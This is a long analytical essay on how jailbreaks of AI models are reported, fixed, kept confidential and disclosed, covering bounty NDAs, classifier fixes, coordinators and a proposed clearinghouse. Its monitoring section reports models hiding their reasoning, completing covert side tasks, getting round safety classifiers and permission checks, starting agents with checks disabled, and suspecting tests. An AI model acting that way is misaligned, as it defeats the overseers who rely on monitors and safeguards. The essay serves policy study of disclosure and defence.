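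Anthropic decides which jailbreaks qualify for payment at its "sole criteria and discretion", and its terms describe no appeal. Vetting doesn't explain why the company should have the last word. The rubric is internal, and the NDA prevents researchers from showing a rejected jailbreak to another expert without permission. These decisions can be close. In the 2025 challenge, a $20,000 prize depended on how much a technique could change from question to question and still count as universal. Anthropic explained that decision publicly and paid the borderline entrant anyway, but researchers in the private rounds have no assurance that it would do either for them.

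## Fixing the flaw, warning other developers and publishing

Once a developer accepts that the chemical weapons jailbreak is real and serious, it has to fix the safeguard, decide who else should know, and agree with the researcher on what she may publish. In software, releasing a patch usually settles most of this. A model's developer may never have a fix that does the same, because it can block the technique she reported without knowing whether a small change would make it work again.

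### What a fix can be

Changing a classifier is often the quickest fix because the developer doesn't have to alter the model. The developer can train the classifier on examples of the new technique or make it block more borderline requests, which Anthropic does by widening its safety margin. Retraining the model to refuse is a more fundamental fix, but it can also change behaviour unrelated to the jailbreak, so the developer has to repeat its other tests.

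The developer can also restrict access. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing and exploit development, which security professionals do every day, until Anthropic has better ways to limit these uses to people it trusts. Closer monitoring is a weaker measure because, by the time the developer finds and closes accounts that use the jailbreak, some users may already have the answers they wanted.

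Finally, the developer can accept the risk. Under Anthropic's security bounty rules of May 2026, a report that only leads the company to describe a risk in its documentation may earn $100. Anthropic also explains in the rules that Claude Code, its coding assistant, can change any file in its working folder if the user lets it edit without asking. Other software may then run those files, and Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility. That is reasonable when the person who chose the setting bears the risk, but documenting a flaw that could help someone make a nerve agent would not protect the potential victims.

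The same rules include an example of how a developer can address a whole class of flaws at once. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands, and Anthropic was working on a general fix for ways to bypass that request. In the meantime, it was likely to close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. This avoids a long series of narrow patches, but reporters earn nothing for flaws that stay open until the fix is finished.

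### How Anthropic repaired Fable 5

The best-documented jailbreak fix is the one that ended Fable 5's suspension. When Anthropic's new classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that in the few cases where Amazon's technique still gets past the classifier, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The classifier blocks over 99% of attempts, but someone who keeps trying may still get through. At a block rate of exactly 99%, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. This is one reason to back up the classifier with monitoring and other safeguards.

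The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how large the increase is, but even a small one can affect many people. For example, a service might receive 10 million coding requests a day, 100 of which use the jailbreak. A classifier that stops 99 of those 100 but blocks an extra 0.1% of harmless requests would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate tasks a day, or roughly 100 for each attack it stops. Passing blocked requests to an older model reduces the disruption, because the programmer still gets an answer.

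Developers don't seem to publish how long they take to fix jailbreaks. The closest figure is the 19 days between the suspension of Fable 5 on 12 June and its return on 1 July, but this is a poor guide to ordinary cases. The period included negotiations with the government and tests of the new safeguards, so the classifier itself may have taken much less time. Anthropic also had an exceptional reason to hurry, since its best public model was earning nothing.

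Anthropic's normal rules set no deadline for fixing a flaw. The company promises to acknowledge a security report within three business days and then to fix the problem "promptly" and "to the extent feasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave want someone to publish how long fixes take for each model, which would show whether the time for Fable 5 was typical.

### Checking that it stays fixed

When retesting, the developer should go beyond the reported prompt and change the wording, language, subject and number of exchanges to see whether the technique still works. If engineers test the classifier on the same examples they trained it on, a perfect score shows little more than that it learned those examples.

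When Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports a flaw, it gives the developer representative examples but may hold some attacks back. It can then try these on the repaired model to check whether the fix also works against attacks the developer hasn't seen. The researcher with the chemical weapons jailbreak could do the same if the developer let her retest. She would have to share the technique itself and hold back only variants, because the developer needs to understand the technique to fix it.

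Old techniques also need retesting on new models, because some keep working, as 11 old jailbreaks did on Fable 5. In *One jailbreak made headlines*, 0DIN describes its job as testing every model against everything that has ever worked. A developer can run the same kind of check automatically before each release, using every jailbreak it has received.

For its most sensitive safeguards, Anthropic has promised the US government early access to new models and to the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so that officials can test both. This adds an outside check, but Anthropic hasn't made the same promise to outsiders who find jailbreaks.

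### Embargoes and agreements without an end date

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, a finder agrees to wait perhaps a few months before publishing and can tell other affected companies privately in the meantime. The biology programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI have much stricter terms.

Participants in Anthropic's programme may say publicly that it exists and that they take part in it. Without the company's permission, they may not reveal jailbreaks ("even resolved ones"), the test questions, classifier details, information about the models or the names of other participants. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely, with no further obligation to them.

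OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI used this wording in its *Bio bug bounty* for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and again in the round for GPT-5.5 nine months later.

Neither company's public description gives an end date for the secrecy. The contracts aren't public and could include one, but under Anthropic's rule on resolved jailbreaks, a fix alone doesn't release the finder from secrecy.

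There are reasonable arguments for this confidentiality. A software patch removes the faulty code, but a classifier may only recognise the technique and close variants of it. An attacker who read how the technique worked could look for a variant that gets past the classifier, or try the original on another company's model. The test questions are also hazardous, however good the safeguards become, and if they leaked, the company would have to write a new set.

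These reasons strongly support keeping prompts, questions and answers secret for a long time, perhaps forever, but only weakly support stopping a researcher from telling anyone that she found a universal jailbreak in a named model and that the company took four months to fix it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) now do more for companies' reputations than for public safety. A government can't judge how well safeguards work if the people who break them aren't allowed to tell it. Customers can't compare companies, and a rival with the same weakness may never learn of it. The person who found it could warn the rival, but it isn't clear that her NDA allows this.

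Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about governments. After the Fable 5 suspension, it promised to notify the appropriate US officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse. But Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and the promise doesn't cover other governments.

Strict terms may also drive skilled people away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. When OpenAI opened its GPT-5.5 round, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants would be silenced and would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One was interested in the subject but called the NDA "a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X, where nobody controls the timing. A few forum comments can't show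 how many good researchers stay away, and people who would have posted anyway may not have applied under any terms.

### Publishing without the recipe

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise. The agreement would still keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but the researcher could describe her work in general terms once the company had fixed the jailbreak or a set period had passed. She could tell government bodies and other developers whose models were affected about the jailbreak at any time.

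A general account of the chemical weapons jailbreak might include the model and version, and the fact that one technique worked on most of the questions she tried. It could also include the dates of the report, the company's reply and the fix, along with the result of a retest. Customers and regulators would learn a good deal from this account, which would contain nothing new to a chemist.

Deciding how much of the method to reveal is difficult. "I used a multi-step technique" reveals almost nothing, so other researchers can't learn from it. Naming the family of techniques is more useful to them but also gives attackers a starting point. The researcher and the company could decide this case by case, provided the company can't use a disagreement to stop the researcher from publishing anything at all.

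Anthropic already accepts more open terms in its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no NDA, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber programme straight after the government forced its model offline.

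That is plausible, but the subjects also differ. If a jailbroken model finds a vulnerability in a program, the program's maker can fix it, which makes the answer much less useful. There is no comparable fix to protect people from a nerve agent. This justifies keeping the answers secret in biology and chemistry, but it doesn't explain why anyone should need permission to publish a general account of a repaired jailbreak.

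Coordinating the timing of disclosure can also let a developer block publication. Under its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but they may not reveal even that a vulnerability exists until the company confirms in writing that they can. The rules set no deadline for that confirmation.

### The deadlines Anthropic sets for others

Anthropic's models also find vulnerabilities in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to reports the company sends from 1 January 2027. The company aims to publish details after 30 days for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. The limit for earlier reports is 90 days.

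If attackers are already using the vulnerability, the target falls to 7 days, with a possible 7-day extension. In other cases, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and publish when the time runs out. After a patch is released, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

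This policy generally doesn't cover reports that outsiders send to Anthropic. The company thus gives a volunteer who maintains free software 30 days to deal with a serious flaw, but gives no date to a researcher who reports a biological jailbreak to it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because software bugs usually have a clear repair and jailbreaks may not. But the policy allows extensions for hard repairs, and Anthropic has far more engineers than most of the projects it reports to. Users of a hosted model also have nothing to install, so the main reason for the final 30-day wait doesn't apply.

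### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce published its vulnerability disclosure policy in August 2026. It follows AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent evaluations that requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce divides its findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, offers malicious people real help with causing harm in the near term, and has a specific, feasible technical fix. This category includes ordinary software vulnerabilities and a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and those involving biological or offensive cyber capabilities. Transluce tells the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days, unless the developer is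 making a good-faith effort and both sides agree to wait.

Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing a behavioural flaw, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech or bad responses to people in mental distress. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to finish it in time, and whether keeping the flaw secret would protect anyone. If a chatbot encourages delusions, for example, early publication helps people choose a safer product and gives attackers little they can use.

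This division is sensible, but requiring a feasible fix creates a problem. A universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to stop is more dangerous than one that is easy to fix, yet read strictly, the definition wouldn't count it as a security vulnerability, and the 60-day limit wouldn't apply. Transluce probably doesn't intend this reading, since it lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability.

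Transluce's policy has several exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would help someone make a weapon, especially if people can download the model and nobody can patch it. It may refuse to give advance notice to developers that offer no safe harbour or have retaliated against researchers. If it tests a model under a binding NDA, the NDA can override the policy.

| Terms | When the finder may publish | Telling other developers |
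|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology programme | With Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Not clearly allowed |
| OpenAI, biology programme | No date given; all findings under NDA | Not clearly allowed |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks | After coordinating the timing | Allowed |
| Anthropic, security bounty | After written confirmation | Allowed for similar flaws in their services |
| Anthropic, as finder, from 2027 | After 30 or 45 days, or on release of a patch | Aims to notify all affected projects |
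| Transluce, security vulnerabilities | Generally within 60 days | May notify them |

### One technique, three companies

If the chemical weapons jailbreak also works on models from two other companies and only the first company fixes it, attackers can switch to those models.

The researcher can tell each company herself, but she has to find three channels, fill in three forms and agree on three publication dates, and she can't safely publish until the latest of those dates. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms to report a widely shared flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. To find out which companies to tell, she has to test the jailbreak on each one's model, often in breach of the company's terms. If she joined the first company's bounty, its NDA may prevent her from contacting the others.

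A company that receives her report can instead pass it on through the Frontier Model Forum. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the arrangement, which all the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum had already helped notify researchers at other firms of several jailbreaks that Anthropic published.

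Antitrust law restricts what rivals may coordinate, so the Frontier Model Forum built legal and technical protections for exchanging information and limits what recipients may do with a report. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. Under these, a member could use another's jailbreak to improve its safeguards, build a test or train a model to close a known safety gap, but not to win customers from the company that shared it.

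There is some evidence that members use the agreement. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members have shared whole repositories of jailbreaks. In May, the Forum added that shared information had led to concrete improvements at member firms. It didn't say how many jailbreaks were shared, give an example of a fix or say how quickly warnings reached other members. Longpre and colleagues saw little sign of such sharing, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the Forum's account, because the exchange is confidential and was only a few months old when they consulted developers and researchers in mid-2025.

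The Forum argues that voluntary sharing works better than compulsory reporting for near misses and early warnings. It says companies would share less if sharing could oblige them to report to a regulator. This is a fair point about incentives, but the Forum is an association of the companies that would have to report. An unused jailbreak is the kind of early warning it has in mind, and the main laws don't require companies to report one, so much depends on whether voluntary sharing works.

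It also has a large gap in its membership, which in May 2026 consisted of Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's ranking, wasn't a member, and neither were the Chinese developers. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership. Until it does, a member's warning can reach companies with some of the strongest safeguards without reaching those that most need it. The researcher has no way to learn whether anyone passed her report on.

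### From FLARE-AI to a coordinator

Her remaining option is a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which can contact every affected company for her. According to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026), the joint guidance from CISA and its partners supports using coordinators alongside a company's own programme or in its place.

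CERT/CC handles cases in VINCE, a web platform where the reporter, the affected vendors and CERT/CC staff can discuss a vulnerability. On CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the reporter can use a pseudonym, ask CERT/CC not to share her contact details with vendors, and add comments that only its staff will read. CERT/CC aims to respond within three days. The reporter needs a VINCE account to talk to the vendors or follow the case, and a vendor without one can't see her report.

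FLARE-AI connects to this system. Its form suggests recipients based on the model the reporter names. If she selects CERT/CC, her report goes into VINCE in a machine-readable format. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists from CERT/CC and a related AI security team then review it and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also publish a vulnerability note.

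Much of this was still planned when FLARE-AI launched, and Zhu and colleagues described delivery as "not fully active". The connection to VINCE exists, but neither Carnegie Mellon nor Zhu and colleagues describe a jailbreak that has gone through it from report to fix.

CISA, the US agency that sponsors CERT/CC's work, scheduled the launch of its own platform, VINCE-NT, for 17 September 2026 and will accept reports only there after 17 November. Researchers can still use the older VINCE to reach CERT/CC, but a report that FLARE-AI sends there may not be enough to get CISA to act on a jailbreak.

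CERT/CC's experience is useful mainly for deciding when to disclose. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* says the usual aim is for the agency, the vendors and the reporter to disclose simultaneously, so that no company's notice exposes another's customers. Simultaneous disclosure is harder with jailbreaks, because one developer may adjust a classifier in days while another doesn't have one.

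### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would do this work full time. It would have four functions:

- take in reports from users and researchers all year, after checking who they are and setting limited confidentiality terms
- grade them against one standard, with outside specialists to check dangerous answers
- notify all affected developers and relevant governments at once, under an embargo, and help developers share repairs
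- help finders publish with credit when the embargo ends, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each company takes to fix them

The researcher would then send one report, get one decision and know when she could speak publicly. A company couldn't suppress her finding by ignoring an e-mail. These would be improvements, but the proposal leaves some hard problems unsolved.

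The clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models and some of the harmful answers they produced. Longpre and colleagues warn that any central collection of flaws attracts attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this danger because it doesn't keep reports by default. A clearinghouse can't do that, because it has to grade reports and might host shared data for training classifiers. It could delete answers once a specialist has checked them, and leave full transcripts with the developer, which already has them in its logs. It would still need security closer to a weapons laboratory's than an ordinary charity's. Identity checks would also exclude people who will report only anonymously, whose reports CERT/CC accepts.

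If developers fund the clearinghouse by paying a bounty for each valid jailbreak, those with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to leave or dispute the grades. A fixed contribution based on revenue would remove that incentive, but the clearinghouse would still depend on money from the companies it judges, as Gray Swan does for its contests. Public money would avoid this, but it would give a government influence over a body that might have to criticise that government's favoured suppliers.

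**Unwilling companies.** CERT/CC can publish a vulnerability after 45 days whether or not the vendor cooperates, which gives vendors a reason to reply. A clearinghouse couldn't credibly threaten to publish a working chemical weapons jailbreak. It could announce that a named company had failed to fix a severe one, but attackers would then know which model to try, and the company would be embarrassed. A regulator has more power, though the Fable 5 case shows that a government may use it crudely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearinghouse's figures could one day support compulsory deadlines for fixes. Until a law sets those deadlines, the clearinghouse would depend on companies choosing to take part.

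The same technique might produce a full synthesis route from one company's model and a muddled paragraph from another's that is weaker at chemistry. A single grade for both would either understate the danger of the first model or alarm the second company's customers for no reason. The clearinghouse could give the technique one score for how widely it works and how easily people can learn it, then grade the harm separately for each model. This would require more work from scarce specialists, and the grades would need updating whenever a company released a new model. A company with a weak model could also go on ignoring the jailbreak until its next model was good enough at chemistry to make it dangerous. To prevent that, the embargo and the request for a fix would have to apply to every affected company, whatever its grade.

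## How companies disclose the known limits of their safeguards

If the researcher with the chemical weapons jailbreak signs an NDA, the public will probably learn about the weakness only from the developer. Developers describe such weaknesses mainly in system cards, the documents they publish with each model, and in blog posts when they change a safeguard. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but lets them decide most of the detail, so one company may give a success rate while another only calls its safeguards strong.

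### What a useful statement contains

Anthropic writes that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks. This is honest, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between two models or show a regulator whether a new model is safer than the last. They need more specific information:

- which requests the developer wants the safeguard to block
- which related requests it leaves alone
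- who tested it, for how long and with what access
- what got through
- which weaknesses the developer hasn't fixed
- how often it blocks harmless requests
- what the developer has changed since release

These items are hard to interpret separately. A low miss rate means little unless the developer also reports how many harmless requests its safeguards block. A long list of failures can indicate weak safeguards or thorough testing.

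A safeguard's intended scope matters most when someone claims a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, an outsider claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic hadn't yet published its detailed list of what the model's cyber classifiers should block, so outsiders had little to judge the claim against.

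### Fable 5's four categories and its safety margin

Anthropic published that list about three weeks after the launch. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, mainly by how much more the answers would help attackers than defenders. "Dual use" means that attackers and defenders can use the same help.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
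| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow it; a block is probably an error |

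The list is unusually specific, and Anthropic admits where the categories are debatable. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as those for evading detection, but Anthropic blocks them anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

Anthropic also lists subjects that these classifiers don't cover, including fraud without malware, cheating in games, web scraping and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Other classifiers block some of these subjects, and there are some that Anthropic doesn't consider harmful, but it doesn't specify which subjects are in each group. Someone who gets Fable 5 to write a convincing scam message therefore can't tell from the list whether a safeguard has failed.

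The safety margin consists mostly of low-risk requests, so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers gets answers to requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, rather than the wide range a universal jailbreak gets. At the end of June, Anthropic believed that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had been minor.

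This is a sensible way to build a classifier, but it also gives the company a ready explanation for any bypass. Outsiders often can't check that explanation because they can't see what the model produced. Anthropic writes that it allows "many" low-risk requests and blocks "a large fraction", but it would help to state the percentage of test requests the classifiers blocked in each category. These results would fit in the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, which has sections on how well the safeguards cover cyber harms and how they treat defensive coding.

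### Who tested the safeguards and what got through

Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing before Fable 5's release, including an external bug bounty, found no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). How reassuring this is depends on who did the testing. If the testers succeeded at the same rate as participants in Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, 1,000 hours of testing would find no universal jailbreak 76% of the time.

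Experts can be much faster. On 30 April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Policy Pulse* reports that the Institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. The six hours aren't directly comparable with Fable 5's thousand, because the models and the testers' access differed. Readers can learn little from a total of hours unless the developer also describes the testers' skills and what they knew about the safeguards.

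The Institute's finding is a good example of what to publish about a jailbreak. The Institute reported how widely the technique worked and how much effort it took, without giving attackers a method. *Policy Pulse* complains that the finding was buried below the results on GPT-5.5's hacking abilities, although people who run disclosure programmes needed it more than those results. Readers would also want to know whether OpenAI fixed the weakness and whether the Institute tested the fix.

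Developers don't always give a finding about their safeguards' limits the same prominence in every document. The Institute's quick jailbreak of Fable 5 appears in the model card, but Anthropic's public statement on the suspension emphasised that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. A customer who read only the statement would not have learned of the Institute's jailbreak, which was the more informative finding.

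System cards also come out too early to contain some of the best evidence. OpenAI gave its biology bounty less than a page in the GPT-5.5 system card. In a passage quoted in *GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, the company wrote that it had launched the programme and would let selected researchers submit universal jailbreaks. It had no results to report yet. It would have to add them to the card later, which few readers would notice, or publish them separately, which it hasn't done for its earlier rounds.

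Anthropic has since changed how it summarises its tests. In the executive summaries of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it writes that it hasn't found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Critical is the top level of the company's draft severity scale. If Anthropic means the word in that sense, the statement doesn't rule out jailbreaks rated high, the next level down.

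The scale scores secret techniques lower than public ones, so the absence of critical jailbreaks partly reflects how well people kept their techniques secret. A count at every severity level would be much clearer. Both cards say more plainly that Anthropic has widened the safety margin while it works on its classifiers. Anthropic describes the wider margin for Opus 5.5 as temporary.

### What "over 99% of cases" means

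Anthropic's most precise public claim about a fix is that Fable 5's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. News coverage repeated the figure, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) specified that it applies only to the technique that led to the export controls, not to jailbreaks in general.

Suppose that exactly 1% of attempts pass and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*n*. It reaches one half at 69 attempts, which a script could make quickly. Small changes in the pass rate make a big difference:

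| Share of attempts that pass | Attempts for an even chance of one success | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 19 | 80 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

Anthropic doesn't state how many attempts it made, so "over 99%" could describe either of the last two rows and could even be consistent with the first. If it blocked all of 100 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval would still allow a true pass rate of up to 3.7%. The upper limit would be 1.2% for five passes in 1,000 attempts and 0.7% for 50 passes in 10,000, so only the largest of these tests would firmly support the claim.

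Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. The classifier might always catch 99 out of 100 wordings of the technique and always miss the other one. Repeating a blocked wording would then never work, but someone who kept trying new wordings would have an even chance of finding one that worked within about 69 tries. That wording would then work every time, for them and for anyone they shared it with. The danger would be much greater than if every wording had a 1% chance of getting through, but the published percentage would be the same.

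Attackers also learn from refusals, so their later attempts may be better than their first. But Anthropic monitors usage and can close accounts. If it stopped an attacker after 20 attempts, the chance of a success from that account would fall to 18%, although the attacker could open another account. An attacker may also need more than one answer. At a 1% pass rate, getting ten separate answers would take about 1,000 attempts on average if the attempts were independent.

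To judge the claim, readers would need to know how many attempts were made, how many passed, how many different wordings were tried, and whether an attempt was one prompt or a whole conversation. The most informative figure would be how often skilled testers succeed when they can retry and adapt the technique, as attackers can. Readers would also need to know how many more harmless requests were blocked.

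### Harmless requests and later changes

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. That average included people who never asked about biology or security. Biologists had a very different experience because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reported that Fable 5's classifiers triggered 42% of the time on a benchmark called FrontierBench, compared with 5% for the later Claude Opus 5. Because the rate can vary this much between users and tasks, a developer should report it for each profession or type of task as well as the overall average.

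Outsiders can measure how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unofficial test by seconds0, put harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. The write-up warns that Anthropic can adjust the classifier on its own servers without changing the model, so any result describes the classifier only at the time of the test. Measuring how many harmful requests get through is much harder for outsiders, because they would need a set of dangerous questions, permission to ask them and an expert to judge the answers.

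Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards repeatedly during 2026:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's description of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cyber classifier | Blocks one technique in over 99% of cases; flags harmless coding requests more often |
| 7 August | More precise biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology requests passed to a weaker model |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, which may look for vulnerabilities in source code | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch |
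| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The last figure comes from early testing on three of Anthropic's products. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) breaks it down into falls of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks and 40% in biology blocks. If those were the only kinds of block, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cybersecurity. That is a useful hint about which users the blocks affected most, but readers shouldn't have to work it out from percentages.

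A percentage reduction doesn't show how many people still run into the safeguard. An 85% reduction could take a service from 1,000 blocks a day to 150, or from 100,000 to 15,000. Readers also can't multiply the reductions to get a current rate, because one counts biology requests that went to another model and another counts all blocks on a later version.

A developer can make a classifier block fewer requests by improving its accuracy or by permitting more uses. Anthropic did some of both. It rewrote its biology classifier's rules to separate ordinary medical questions from risky research, and it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as it had with Opus 5. Customers may welcome both changes, but only the new biology rules are evidence of a better classifier.

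Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1, and that its new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It could support these claims by running the old and new classifiers on the same secret set of harmful requests and publishing both miss rates. Attackers would learn almost nothing from those rates about how to get past either classifier.

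Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of launch because users objected. The safeguard had made Fable 5 silently give worse answers when someone asked for help with training advanced language models. Critics argued that this made it hard to trust any result from the model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic then agreed to pass these requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the users. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated 11 June, records that an earlier version of the card described the original safeguard. Developers could, with little effort, keep a dated changelog like this for every significant change to a safeguard.

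### When monitoring gets harder

If a jailbreak gets past a classifier, the developer may still catch it by monitoring what the model does. One method is to read the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working out an answer, but this fails if the reasoning stops revealing what the model is doing.

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, is among the best it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI similarly says that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor.

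It is good that companies publish this, since it doesn't make their products look good. But "harder to monitor" could mean that the monitor misses one more case in a thousand or that it misses half of them. A developer could plant known examples of misuse in its test traffic and report what share the monitor caught on the old and new models. It should also report how often the monitor raised a false alarm.

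Readers also need the total behind a rate to work out how many cases it represents. Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 getting round safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In ten million completions, that would mean fewer than 1,000 cases. The figure covers only what the monitor detected, so a poor monitor would also produce a low rate.

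Good test results may also predict real behaviour less well than they used to. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

### Outside scores of company disclosure

The Future of Life Institute has graded developers' safety practices since 2024, using a panel of outside experts on AI and governance. Its Summer 2026 index covered disclosure and bug bounties, among other topics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment. On the index's scale, a C+ means "uneven validity or elicitation" (elicitation is getting a model to show what it can really do) and "little external input". Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

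The grades are a reasonable summary of expert opinion, but they cover too much else to show how a company handles jailbreaks. Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks and Google excludes them from its programmes, yet both got a C+. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison was more useful because it listed what each company offered. Meta's programme, for example, covered only privacy and security problems.

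Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a company one point for each item of information it discloses, up to 100. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had also changed some of the items. The total also covers topics such as training data and computing power, so a company could gain points without revealing anything new about jailbreaks of its models. The separate items on safeguards and disclosure policies are more relevant to vulnerability reports, but a company can earn those points by publishing information even if its safeguards don't work.

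Reviewers can also study system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a review that assessed transparency and verifiability by comparing the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Comparing cards over time can reveal when a company stops publishing an unflattering figure.

Comparing companies by their own test results is difficult. For models released in 2025, Anthropic reported stopping 96% of prompt injections when its model used tools, or 99.4% with additional safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Fujitsu found GPT-5 vulnerable to about 20% of the attacks it tried, while OpenAI gave two older models a score of 0.86 on a test of whether they followed the right instructions. VentureBeat pointed out that these results used different measures and attacks. The blogger thezvi suggests that every company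 should run every test that any of them runs. This would make the figures comparable, but it would also tempt companies to train their models for the shared tests, so an outside body would have to keep some tests secret.

### Why companies keep quiet

The best reason for a developer not to disclose its safeguards' limits is that the information may help attackers, though some kinds would help them much more than others. Publishing the number of hours testers worked or the share of harmless requests a classifier blocks wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. A list of permitted requests reveals little that an attacker couldn't learn in an afternoon with the model. But if a developer announces that its model has an unfixed universal jailbreak for chemical weapons, attackers learn that there is one to find, even if the announcement doesn't describe the technique.

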